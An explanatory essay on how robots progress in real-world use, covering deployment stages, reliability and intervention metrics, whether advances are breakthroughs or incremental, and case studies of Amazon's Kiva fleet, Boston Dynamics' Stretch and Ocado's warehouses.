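# How fast, and in what way, robots advance in real-world use

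## Robots at work: what is deployed and how it is measured

Robots are programmed machines that move about, handle objects or position tools with some autonomy. ISO, the international standards body, uses a similar definition in its draft robotics vocabulary, which covers everything from factory arms to wearable machines. Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association. Most repeat a program an engineer wrote for one task.

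Robots that can cope with unfamiliar objects and places are much easier to find in videos than in workplaces. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) describes a significant gap between showing a robot do a chore and proving that it can do the chore reliably. People who follow the field disagree about what closes that gap, and therefore about when robots will take over physical work. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which robots are already in use and what their makers' figures measure.

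### Kinds of robot

The typical industrial robot is an arm that runs a fixed program. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) bases its statistics on ISO's definition, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", which roughly means a jointed arm whose motions an engineer can reprogram. One such arm may weld the same joint on thousands of car frames, and it needs each frame to arrive in the same place. Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* that such machines have "little or no ability to deviate" from their instructions.

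Mobile robots carry goods around warehouses, factories and hospitals. Makers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, according to another of the federation's releases, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). These count as service robots, which ISO (2021) defines as robots that do useful tasks for people or equipment, so they are not included in the five million. Amazon alone has more than a million robotic units, most with limited autonomy. Many mobile robots need a person at both ends of the trip. In Miller's example, a warehouse worker loads a robot, it drives itself to the production line, and an assembly worker unloads it.

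A robot arm that handles varied objects may look much like a welding arm, but it uses cameras and software to choose where to grip and how hard. Roboticists call grasping, placing, pushing and assembling things "manipulation". *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that packs goods onto fabric shelves in a warehouse with more than a million different items. The robot has only approximate figures for an item's size and weight, and often no advance information about its shape or softness.

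Self-driving vehicles include robotaxis such as Waymo's, haul trucks in mines, delivery robots on sidewalks, and drones. Their work is mostly getting somewhere without touching anything.

Humanoids have a roughly human body plan so that they can work in places built for people. About 7,000 full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 cm, were sold in 2025. Most of their current uses are specialized, and many require teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a person controlling it, so a teleoperated humanoid is not autonomous, though a simple robot arm behind a fence may well be.

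### From demonstration to production

A demonstration shows that a robot can do something under conditions that its makers chose. Deployment means real work at a customer's or operator's site. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the progress of AI, rates tasks on a scale of five stages:

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and the core abilities remain unproven even in a controlled setting.
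- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown the individual skills, but under severe constraints, and real use is not close.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability, so that a company could consider deployment.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of operations.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the safety and quality standards of the field.

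Customers run a pilot to learn whether a robot is worth buying in large numbers. In November 2026, the warehouse operator GXO and the robot maker Apptronik announced a plan to deploy up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years, subject to successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Because the rollout depends on those trials, the project is still a pilot for now.

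### Epoch AI's survey of tasks

In 2026 Epoch AI applied this scale to 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. It chose tasks that matter economically, require skills useful elsewhere, and had been attempted by enough robots to judge. For each task it considered the best robot of any shape, excluding those that follow a script or a remote operator. It weighed reliability, speed relative to a person, cost, and transfer, which is a robot's ability to handle new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining.

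| Stage | Industry | Home | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing items of varying fragility and weight | – | Maneuvering underwater |
| Pilot deployment | – | – | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | – |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | – |
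| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | – |

Epoch AI drew its evidence from company demonstrations, technical papers, commercial deployments and interviews with roboticists, and ran no trials of its own. A couple of good deployments are enough to put a task in the top row.

Warehouse picking is the only manipulation task in production, and two robots got it there. Amazon's Vulcan moves items between storage pods and other compartments at close to human speed and calls for help when it cannot handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cartons from shipping containers, apparently faster than people do, although an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Both benefit from a simple task and a stable environment that engineers can arrange around the robot.

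Robots have become faster at sorting packages since the survey. Epoch AI based its rating on an hour of unedited video from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, in which the robot was about 95% accurate and four times slower than an average worker. In May 2026, OODA Loop reported, Figure livestreamed newer robots that sorted 88,000 packages in roughly 72 hours, or one every three seconds. A human intern then narrowly beat the robots over ten hours, sorting 12,924 packages to their 12,732, according to My AI News' *Figure AI Humanoid Robot Narrowly Loses to Human Intern* (2026). With a gap of only 1.5%, speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using robots for this task. However, the livestream was a demonstration, and it covered only a small part of a sorting center's work.

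Robots are much less advanced at assembly. One research robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, but it took 27 seconds for each and the ports were easy to reach. No robot had tried to wire the inside of a PC case, where space is tight and cables bend. The rating depends a good deal on using PC wiring as the test, because the Chinese battery maker CATL already has humanoids plugging flexible cables into battery packs. CATL says they are 99% reliable and work at human speed. The closest attempt at furniture assembly was a Berkeley robot that held one type of plank in position while a person drove all the screws.

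Such judgments can quickly become outdated, as robots' work with small objects shows. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, had a robot unlock a lockbox and a door with a key, about five times slower than a person. Its average success rate across a set of similar challenge tasks was around 52%, and the company did not show the robot opening any other lock. Still, the man who devised the challenge had expected key insertion to require a sense of force, and he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do, given enough demonstrations to learn from.

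Among household tasks, robots are furthest along in laundry and tidying, because they have done both in houses that were not in their training data. The largest body of real work is limited to towels, which are more uniform than a family's laundry. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 of them for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Kitchen work remains harder. No robot has cleaned a kitchen from start to finish, and only specialized appliances have cooked pasta or made a salad.

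All three navigation tasks are in pilot or production. Autonomous submersibles inspect pipes and cables for paying customers, wheeled robots and drones deliver meals within small zones of a few cities, and self-driving wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport, though possibly along predetermined routes. Epoch AI says navigation is ahead of manipulation because it tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world.

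### What the numbers count

The success rate is the share of attempts that a robot completes correctly, so it depends on which attempts count and what "correctly" means. Roboticists told Epoch AI that reliability in warehouse picking is over 99%. Hudson and colleagues, who counted a stow as successful only if the item went in properly and nothing fell or broke, measured 86% over 100,000 attempts. In about two thirds of the unsuccessful attempts, the robot kept hold of the item and returned it for another try, losing only time. The rest, nearly 5% of all attempts, were defects, meaning failures that someone has to put right, such as a dropped or damaged item. Even if the retries are not counted as failures, this robot's success rate was about 95%, so the roboticists must have been referring to other machines or counting differently.

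An intervention is any time a person must help, correct or take over from the robot, for instance to clear a jam. A robot can run without interventions and still produce defects. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced 24 hours of autonomous sorting "without failure". The roboticist Ayanna Howard, who watched the livestream of the sorting, saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the conveyor, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*.

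Eligibility is the share of tasks a site sends to the robot because someone judges that the robot can do them. At Amazon's stowing stations, a person first inspects every item and withholds some from the robot, including liquids. The design target was for robots to take 80% of the items.

Throughput is the number of tasks completed per hour. Epoch AI puts most robots at three to ten times slower than people and argues that long working hours make up for it. Longer hours close only part of the gap, because twenty hours a day is two and a half times an eight-hour shift, so a robot that is three times slower still finishes less in a day than one worker.

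Transfer has no standard unit of measurement, and the most informative figures come from trials in places that are new to the robot. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results that Figure published in September 2026. Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, counting only tasks finished in full, while a model trained without the company's data on human behavior completed 9%. Such trials are scarce partly because of their price. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* calls individual robot evaluations extremely expensive.

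A hypothetical example shows how these measures interact. Suppose a warehouse handles 10,000 items a day and buys picking robots with a 99% success rate. Staff judge 60% of the items eligible for the robots and leave the other 4,000 to people. The robots make 6,000 attempts, of which 5,940 succeed and 60 fail, including 20 in which an item is dropped or damaged. Suppose also that the maker counts an attempt as a success even when a remote operator helped, and that operators helped with 240 of the 5,940. The robots then handled 5,700 items on their own, or 57% of the day's work, and over a 20-hour day a remote operator had to help every five minutes on average.

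Suppose engineers then raise eligibility to 90%. The added items are harder to handle, so the success rate drops to 97%. If operators help on the same share of attempts as before, the robots complete 8,370 items unaided, nearly 50% more than before, even though the advertised success rate has fallen. If a third of the failures are still defects, defects rise from 20 to 90 a day. Whether the warehouse is better off depends on how much a broken item costs.

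### Getting better and spreading

Epoch AI's ratings measure what robots can do. A task can be rated as in production even if only a few warehouses use robots for it and thousands of others still do it by hand. The count of five million industrial robots measures how widely robots have spread, and it could double without robots gaining any new abilities.

Obstacles other than capability also slow the adoption of robots. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, told ITPro that "the real constraint today is not intelligence" but how well robots connect to the software that runs warehouses and factories. The federation's list of obstacles for humanoids, in LiveNews.co.nz, includes both kinds. Manipulation that is not yet robust limits what the robots can do, while missing safety standards, high maintenance costs and a weak business case would slow adoption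 even if the robots worked well.

On the incremental view, robots come into use through thousands of small improvements to existing designs, such as a better gripper, a repaired fault or a retrained model. Machines would then take over physical work one task and one kind of site at a time.

On the breakthrough view, a single advance can bring as much progress as many years at the earlier rate, or make many tasks automatable at once. Such an advance would most likely come from a robot foundation model, a neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on many tasks. Automation could then stay slow for years and speed up sharply once such a model works.

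## How to tell a breakthrough from many small improvements

In both views, robots improve in steps, but the views differ on how large the important steps are. One way to measure a step is by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. This is the size of the advance divided by the yearly rate of progress before it, minus the years that actually passed.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, gives an example in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). A technology scores 600 units on some measure and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new design scores 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the design arrived 95 years early, which AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 95 years.

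### How common large jumps are

The group used this measure to find out how often technology has jumped in the past. Its researchers collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one, they chose metrics with historical data, estimated the earlier rate of progress, and calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new data point was. They called a discontinuity moderate if it was 10 to 100 years ahead and large if it was more than 100. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it.

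They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of warships to the strength of chess programs. They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them. Grace (2020), summarizing the results, counted another five events that caused robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years.

These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for cases with jumps. AI Impacts (2019) described the cases as probably "heavily skewed" toward large discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and rougher count, identified big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It gives a guess that about four of them would prove large and robust under closer study, and says even four is probably too high.

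On average, large, robust jumps made up only 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. The rest came from smaller advances or from jumps too uncertain to count as robust.

Whether progress looks like a breakthrough depends largely on what one measures. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures close to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person can clean in a day. Thirteen of the 16 features jumped more than ten years ahead of their previous trend, but only two of the six performance measures did, and neither jump was large. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, yet they did not clearly give more explosive power for the money. Six performance trends are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to judge robots by the cost of each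 correctly handled item, which is what a warehouse pays for, rather than by a feature such as top speed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers an explanation for why a breakthrough in one ability may hardly improve overall performance. If a task depends on several abilities, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Suppose a robot has to recognize, grip and place an item, and succeeds at each step 95% of the time. It completes about 86% of its attempts. A breakthrough in vision that eliminates recognition errors raises that to only about 90%.

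The measure can also miss two kinds of advance. One is an advance that matters mainly because progress is faster afterward. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, a modest jump by AI Impacts' standards. But records then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. A robot foundation model could similarly bring a small gain at first and quicker gains later. The other is a new ability. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that AI Impacts leaves out jumps that occur when a measure first rises from zero, so the method cannot score a robot that does a job no robot could do before. Counting how many tasks become possible at about the same time is more useful in such cases.

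### Where the savings came from in refineries and factories

Historical trends show how large a jump was, but not how much later progress came from refining the new technology. Economists have used the records of individual industries to study that.

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied cracking, the process that splits heavy oil molecules into lighter ones for gasoline. Refiners introduced nine new cracking processes between 1913 and 1950. Enos divided the progress of each into an "alpha" phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a "beta" phase of later improvement. Beta improvements included larger equipment, advances borrowed from other industries, and greater skill in running the plant. For four of the processes he compared the labor, fuel, raw material and capital needed to produce a fixed amount of output, defined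 by the transportation that the gasoline could power. The figures for labor, in hours, are the most striking:

| Process | At first commercial use | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | – |
| Fluid catalytic cracking | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

The Tube and Tank process and the Houdry process each needed slightly more labor at first than the improved process it replaced. Over the whole period, labor per unit fell by a factor of 140. If every halving counts equally, at least 70% of that reduction came while refiners were improving a process they already had. The share may be higher, because Enos had no figures for improvements to the Houdry process between 1938 and 1942.

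The result is less one-sided for other inputs. The Houdry process used about two thirds less fuel than the improved Tube and Tank process. Enos concluded that inputs overall seemed to fall more when refiners improved a process than when they replaced it.

Fluid catalytic cracking shows that early profits may not reveal a breakthrough. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, it was no more profitable than existing processes in 1942 and realized its potential only through fifty years of improvements. Yet all of those improvements depended on the original idea of letting powdered catalyst flow like a liquid. Enos's percentages show when the savings arrived, but they can't be used to estimate what refiners would have achieved without the new processes.

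The economist Samuel Hollander had even more detailed records. For *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), the chemical company DuPont gave him cost data for several rayon plants over thirty years. He estimated how much each type of technical change had reduced production costs, separating this from the savings that come from producing more. Technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the productivity gains. Tremblay (1998), in *Informal Thinkering*, cites Hollander and Enos as showing that the gains from minor changes can add up to more than those from expensive new technology.

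Tremblay looked for the same pattern in nine pulp and paper mills in Canada and India, using interviews and several years of company records. Large, occasional changes explained little of why some mills did better than others. Continuing small investments mattered much more, as did improvements that the mills never recorded as capital spending. But many of the small investments were linked to the large ones, much as the improvements in refining built on new processes.

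These studies support the view that savings accumulate through many small improvements. They are weaker evidence about robots, because they cover industries that made much the same product for decades, while robots may be asked to take on entirely new tasks. Enos also chose only processes that succeeded. The studies also don't suggest that a breakthrough would quickly show up in the workplace, since inventions in Enos's sample took an average of 11 years to reach a commercial plant.

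### Rearranging known parts

Some advances are hard to classify as either a breakthrough or a series of small improvements. In 1990 the management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described "architectural innovation", in which designers connect familiar components in a new way without changing them much. Their example was a company that makes large ceiling fans and faces a new product, the portable fan. Both fans have blades, a motor and a control system, but the portable fan's parts are smaller and fit together differently.

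Goods-to-person warehouses, where mobile robots bring shelves to workers who used to walk to them, are a comparable case in robotics. The number of items each worker picks per hour can jump even if no robot has become better at seeing or gripping. Someone who looked only at the warehouse's output might credit a breakthrough in robot intelligence, even though tests of the individual robots might show no progress at all. One has to measure the performance of both the whole site and its parts to identify an architectural innovation.

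### Three ways to misread progress

Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 99% cuts its failures tenfold, though the gain looks small on a chart that runs from zero to 100. If the robot makes 1,000 picks a day, its correct picks rise by 10%, from 900 to 990, while its failures fall from 100 to 10. An attendant who can deal with 100 failures a day can then look after ten such robots instead of one. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point and cuts failures tenfold again. The success rate may therefore seem to level off while the failure rate keeps falling by the same factor.

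The choice of scale can decide whether an advance counts as a breakthrough. Suppose people had to help a robot 25 times per thousand picks two years ago and 20 times last year, and a new model reduces this to 2. Measured by the number of interventions avoided, the earlier rate of progress was five a year, so the new model is about two and a half years ahead of the trend. Measured by percentage reduction, the earlier rate was 20% a year, so the model is about nine years ahead. The percentage scale is usually better for estimating how many attendants a site will need, because it counts each halving of their work as equal progress. When AI Impacts assessed AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won a well-known competition in 2012, it addressed this problem by checking the error rate in three mathematical forms. None showed a discontinuity of more than ten years, although only two years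 of earlier results were available for comparison.

Steady progress can also look like a jump when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a person picks an item for 10 cents, a robot does it for 16 cents, and the robot's cost falls by 10% a year. After four years the robot still costs 10.5 cents per pick, and hardly anyone has bought one. A year later it costs 9.4 cents, and orders go from 20 to 2,000. The technology improved by the same percentage in the fifth year as in the first, but orders jumped because the robot became cheaper than a person. Sales figures are therefore poor evidence of a technical breakthrough, though the jump in sales is real and matters to anyone whose job it affects.

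Demonstration videos mislead because the maker chooses which run to publish. A robot that succeeds in only 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, so the company can film all ten and release only a successful one. If the robot's previous version had a measured average of 15%, viewers who compare that figure with the video will think the robot has improved by much more than the actual five percentage points. Long, unedited recordings reduce this problem, but the company still chooses the conditions for filming.

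### Deciding in advance what would count

A skeptic can object that every breakthrough turns out to be a series of small steps on close inspection. The history of cracking supports this objection. Eugène Houdry began his research on catalysts after the First World War, first made gasoline from heavy oil in 1927, and needed another nine years and the backing of two oil companies to get a commercial plant running. Enos admitted that it is "always difficult, if not impossible" to trace an innovation to a single source, and called his own choice of inventions "quite arbitrary". Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* describes innovation as complex, uncertain and somewhat disorderly.

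The objection is right about how inventions come about, but we can still measure their results. If a new model lets a warehouse improve as much in one year as it otherwise would in ten, that matters to its operator however many earlier ideas went into the model. The objection does show that people can argue indefinitely if they choose their measure after seeing the data. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) states that anyone who describes progress as coming in bursts has to specify what they are measuring, the benchmark, and the length of time over which an advance occurs.

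Whether progress looks like a breakthrough can depend on the time window. If engineers update a robot's software 50 times in a year and each update reduces interventions by 4.5%, the weekly progress looks like ordinary tinkering, but interventions fall tenfold over the year. If they had previously been falling by 20% a year, the robot is now about nine years ahead of that trend. Whether this is a breakthrough depends on what caused it. Fifty unrelated repairs would be incremental improvement at an unusually fast pace, but if all the updates depended on one new training method, that method would deserve most of the credit. Engineers can check by running the robot with and without the method on the same items.

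A sensible test for robots at work would measure interventions and defects per thousand items, and the cost of each item handled correctly. It would cover all the items that reach the site, not only those eligible for the robot. A one-year window smooths out weekly updates and is still short enough to be useful for planning. AI Impacts' threshold of ten years' progress could then separate a breakthrough from a good year.

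The incremental view would gain support if failures fell by a similar percentage each year through many separate fixes, none of which accounted for most of the improvement. Each new task or type of site would also need its own long period of engineering. For instance, getting a robot to fold towels would do little to shorten the work of getting it to fold a family's laundry.

The breakthrough view would gain support if interventions fell sharply after companies installed one new model on their existing robots, with the same items and layout. The drop should appear at several sites and disappear when engineers put the old model back. The evidence would be even stronger if a single model moved several unrelated tasks into production within a year or two, with little extra work on each. If output jumped only after a site changed its layout, architectural innovation would be the more likely explanation.

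Any such test will be hard to apply to robots with short records. Two or three years of data give only a rough idea of the earlier rate of progress, so even a large jump might not be robust in AI Impacts' sense. Confirming a lasting change of pace, like the one in airspeed records, would take several more years.

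## Redesigning the workplace and the task to suit the robot

The oldest way to put robots to commercial use is to make the job easier for them. Car makers did this for welding arms by building fixtures that hold every frame in the same place. Warehouse operators later did something similar for mobile robots. One of them, Amazon, now has the world's largest fleet of mobile robots.

### Bringing the shelves to the worker

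Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company founded in 2003, sold systems for goods-to-person warehouses, where robots bring the shelves to the workers. Its founder and two of its engineers, Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, explained how such a warehouse fills an order:

1. Goods wait on portable shelving units about three feet square, known as pods. The pods stand on a grid in the middle of the floor, with workstations around the edge.
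2. A central program assigns the order to a station and chooses which pods and robots to use. It considers how far away each pod is and how many of the needed products it holds.
3. A robot low enough to fit under the shelves plans a route along the grid, drives beneath the pod, lifts it and joins the queue at the station.
4. A person at the station takes the product from a bin picked out by a light or laser pointer, scans it and puts it in a carton.
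5. The robot parks the pod in any empty space. Pods with popular products stay near the stations, and slow sellers go to the back.

With the queue, a new pod arrives every six seconds, so one person can pick about 600 order lines an hour, where a line is one product on an order. The robots don't have to be fast. In an example for a large bookseller, 200 robots serve 25 pickers, who each pick 500 lines an hour. If each pod visit supplies one line, a robot has nearly a minute for each round trip.

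This layout avoids most of the hard problems in robotics. In Amazon's version, robots find their position by reading coded stickers on the floor with a camera, so they do not have to recognize their surroundings. They never grip fragile or floppy objects, because they only lift pods of a known shape from below. They rarely have to predict what a person will do, because only authorized specialists may enter their area. A person does the one step that needs good eyes and hands, which is taking an item out of a crowded bin.

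Wurman and colleagues wrote that the "controlled, known environment" greatly simplified the design and made it practical. They used many textbook techniques, including the A* route-finding algorithm. Staff could even handle surprises by changing the map. When an electrician had to drive a lift onto one customer's floor, staff marked that area as closed in the software, and the robots went around it while the pickers kept working.

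### Amazon's fleet

Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and began with a single type of robot. That robot's current equivalent, Hercules, lifts up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kg). It still follows floor markers, and central planning software still directs it, but it also has a 3D camera that distinguishes people, pods and other robots. A newer model, Titan, lifts twice as much.

Amazon had deployed more than 750,000 robots by late 2024, when it publicized its new warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana. In mid-2025 it announced its millionth, with robots at more than 300 sites. The average was over 3,000 per site, including arms and other types. In 2008, Kiva's team believed that an installation of well over 150 robots was the largest in any single building. Both Amazon figures count robots deployed since 2012, so they may include some that have since been retired, and the earlier figure is only a minimum.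 They indicate the size the fleet reached, but they can't be used to calculate how fast it was growing in 2025.

With so many robots on a floor, traffic jams become a problem. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, presents neural networks trained to predict how a fleet will move. The best of them learned from about five million robot-hours of data. The researchers tested it on seven warehouse floors left out of its training, simulating the robots' movements 60 seconds ahead. Its estimate of the share of time robots lose to traffic was off by 3.4%.

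In its announcement, Amazon credits DeepFleet with cutting the fleet's travel time by 10%. That figure may be a projection, because the announcement is mostly in the future tense and the paper describes better routing as an application still to be developed. Even if the figure is accurate, the gain is incremental, because robots that spend 10% less time traveling can make at most 11% more trips. Where a queue of pods already keeps the picker busy, Amazon would need fewer robots, but the picker would not work any faster.

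Proteus, which Amazon calls its first fully autonomous mobile robot, depends less on a prepared floor because it uses sensors to avoid obstacles and can work around people. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026), the current version moves carts at 25 US sites, but only in dock areas. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a version that can work across warehouse floors and take instructions in ordinary language. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics division, said, "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing." The new version is due in Europe in the first half of 2027, so it has no record in routine use yet. If it works well, Amazon could automate transport in parts of its buildings where people have to be present.

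### Whether Kiva was a breakthrough

Kiva built its warehouse system from existing components. Factories and warehouses had used driverless vehicles since the 1950s, mainly for very heavy loads such as rolls of paper. By the 2000s, cheap wireless communication, computers and robot parts had made small vehicles affordable. Kiva combined these with ordinary shelves and known algorithms, and had the vehicles bring shelves to workers instead of having workers walk to the shelves. Because it connected existing components in a new way, the system was an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense.

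The office supplier Staples installed 30 robots at a Pennsylvania warehouse in 2006 and later bought enough to more than quadruple the system's size. Pickers using the robots filled orders more than twice as fast as colleagues on the old conveyor system. At a candy warehouse the improvement was five- to sixfold, but that was compared with a worker who fetched goods by forklift.

Doubling the picking rate is worth more than ten years of progress unless the rate was already rising by about 7% a year. Wurman and colleagues wrote that the industry had changed surprisingly little in 20 years. They had a product to sell, but if they were roughly right, Kiva passes the ten-year test on picks per worker. Cost per item must have improved less, because customers also had to pay for the robots. Kiva typically projected that a system would pay for itself in one to three years.

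Kiva was an architectural innovation that had as large an effect as a breakthrough at the sites that adopted it, although its robots did not need a breakthrough in intelligence. It spread much more gradually. Amazon took about 13 years to deploy a million robots, and most of the later changes to the machines were incremental.

### Stretch and the choice of an easier task

A robot maker can also leave the building mostly alone and choose a narrower task. Boston Dynamics first tried to enter warehouse work with Handle, a robot that balanced on wheels. The logistics company DHL tested it on goods from tires to shampoo bottles. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics Stretch unloads shipping containers for DHL* quotes a Boston Dynamics representative as saying that a balancing robot "isn't necessarily the best idea" for such work. Handle had to keep turning as it moved boxes, which slowed it down. According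 to Boston Dynamics' *Warehouse Robotics*, the team switched to a new design in 2019. This became Stretch, an arm with suction cups on a sturdy wheeled base.

Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. According to the company's sales brochure, *Heavy Lifting for Peak Throughput* (2026), the boxes must be rectangular and made of cardboard, weigh no more than 50 pounds (23 kg), and have sides of 6 to 36 inches. A worker drives the robot to the trailer, and a telescopic conveyor extends behind it to carry the boxes away. Boston Dynamics says it can install the robot in an existing warehouse in five days or fewer.

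Within those limits, Stretch has to handle a fair amount of variety. In Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics*, Tim Tetzlaff, who leads digital transformation at DHL's contract logistics division, explains that the first lab trials used perfect boxes, so DHL sent samples that were wet, dented or losing their tape. These helped the engineers develop the gripper. Stretch can now pick up a box that has fallen on the floor, and it calls for help when a box has come open, but it cannot unload a container of canoes or ironing boards.

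Reports of the robot's speed differ. The brochure gives 600 to 800 boxes an hour. DHL Group (2025) reported up to 700 in a press release, but its page on robotics partnerships gives up to 500. A newspaper report reposted by Human Progress put one robot in Ohio at about 580, almost twice a person's rate. Tetzlaff says a person may be faster for the first hour but cannot keep up the pace.

By December 2026, Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes and were handling about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). At the brochure's speeds, unloading 800,000 boxes takes 1,000 to 1,333 hours, which 13 to 17 robots could cover by working two eight-hour shifts five days a week. The actual fleet is almost certainly larger, because DHL alone planned to have 20 by the end of 2025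 and the article names ten other customers. Most of the robots must therefore be waiting for trailers much of the time, or working well below the advertised speed.

Simplifying the job did not make deployment quick. DHL and Boston Dynamics began working together in 2018, and DHL first used Stretch commercially in 2023. In June 2025 it had ten of the robots in three countries. It has signed a memorandum of understanding for more than 1,000 others and hopes to have them by 2030. That plan depends partly on teaching Stretch more tasks.

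### Ocado's grid and the sites that closed

Ocado, a British company that began as an online grocer, sells other supermarkets a more thorough redesign. Its warehouses store groceries in bins stacked in a dense block, with no aisles for people to walk through. Wheeled robots run along rails on top, lift out the bins they need and carry them to where the groceries are picked.

Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) reports 23 such warehouses worldwide. Volumes at those outside the UK rose 27% from a year earlier, and 14 sites had robot arms on the grid to pick groceries from the bins. But the average number of modules (Ocado's unit of warehouse capacity) in operation fell from 122 to 115. A year earlier, Ocado Group had expected about 150 by the end of its 2027 financial year.

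The fall followed closures by two large customers. In November 2025 the US supermarket chain Kroger announced it would close three Ocado warehouses, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Kroger (2025) expected a charge of about $2.6 billion from the closures and the poor results of its automated network. It also expected changes to its online business to add about $400 million to operating profit in 2026. Kroger also dropped a planned site in Charlotte and agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, according to Ocado Group's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025). The Canadian grocer Sobeys decided to close its Calgary site.

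These payments made Ocado appear to be growing quickly. Its revenue rose 54% in the first half of 2026, but only 1% excluding the effects of the closures.

The robots' performance probably wasn't the main cause of the closures. Kroger's Detroit warehouse achieved throughput 50% above its original design capacity, and Kroger ordered another module for it, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Ocado delivers strong growth as technology solutions powers EBITDA surge*. Retail Gazette's *Ocado chases new US partners as Kroger retreat hits earnings* (2026) reports that Kroger and Sobeys blamed weaker-than-expected demand. It adds that the closures raised questions about whether large automated warehouses can be profitable in thinly populated areas.

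When demand is low, a robotic warehouse's fixed costs are spread over fewer orders. Suppose a warehouse has fixed costs of $20 million a year and was built for four million orders a year. Those costs come to $5 an order at full volume. If only two million orders arrive, they rise to $10, and faster robots will not help. A supermarket that picks online orders by hand in its stores can schedule fewer hours when demand falls.

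Webvan, an American online grocer of the dot-com era, had met this problem before. It spent several hundred million dollars on a few highly automated warehouses and could not get its costs low enough to make money. Mick Mountz worked there before founding Kiva. His team criticized older automation partly because companies had to buy several years' worth of capacity in advance. A Kiva customer could start with a few stations and add pods and robots as orders grew.

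The British supermarket Asda plans to start using Ocado's technology in the 2027 financial year, and Ocado is talking to several American retailers about newer versions. However, Kroger has delayed another planned site, in Phoenix, by two years, according to Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026).

### Where redesign stops working

The first limit is that robots that need a site built or refitted for them can spread only as fast as companies are willing to do that work. The amount of work varies enormously. Stretch needs a conveyor and a few days of setup, while Kiva's team said a warehouse with 50 stations took weeks. A much larger commitment is a new building like Amazon's in Shreveport, which uses ten times as many robots as the company's other facilities, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*.

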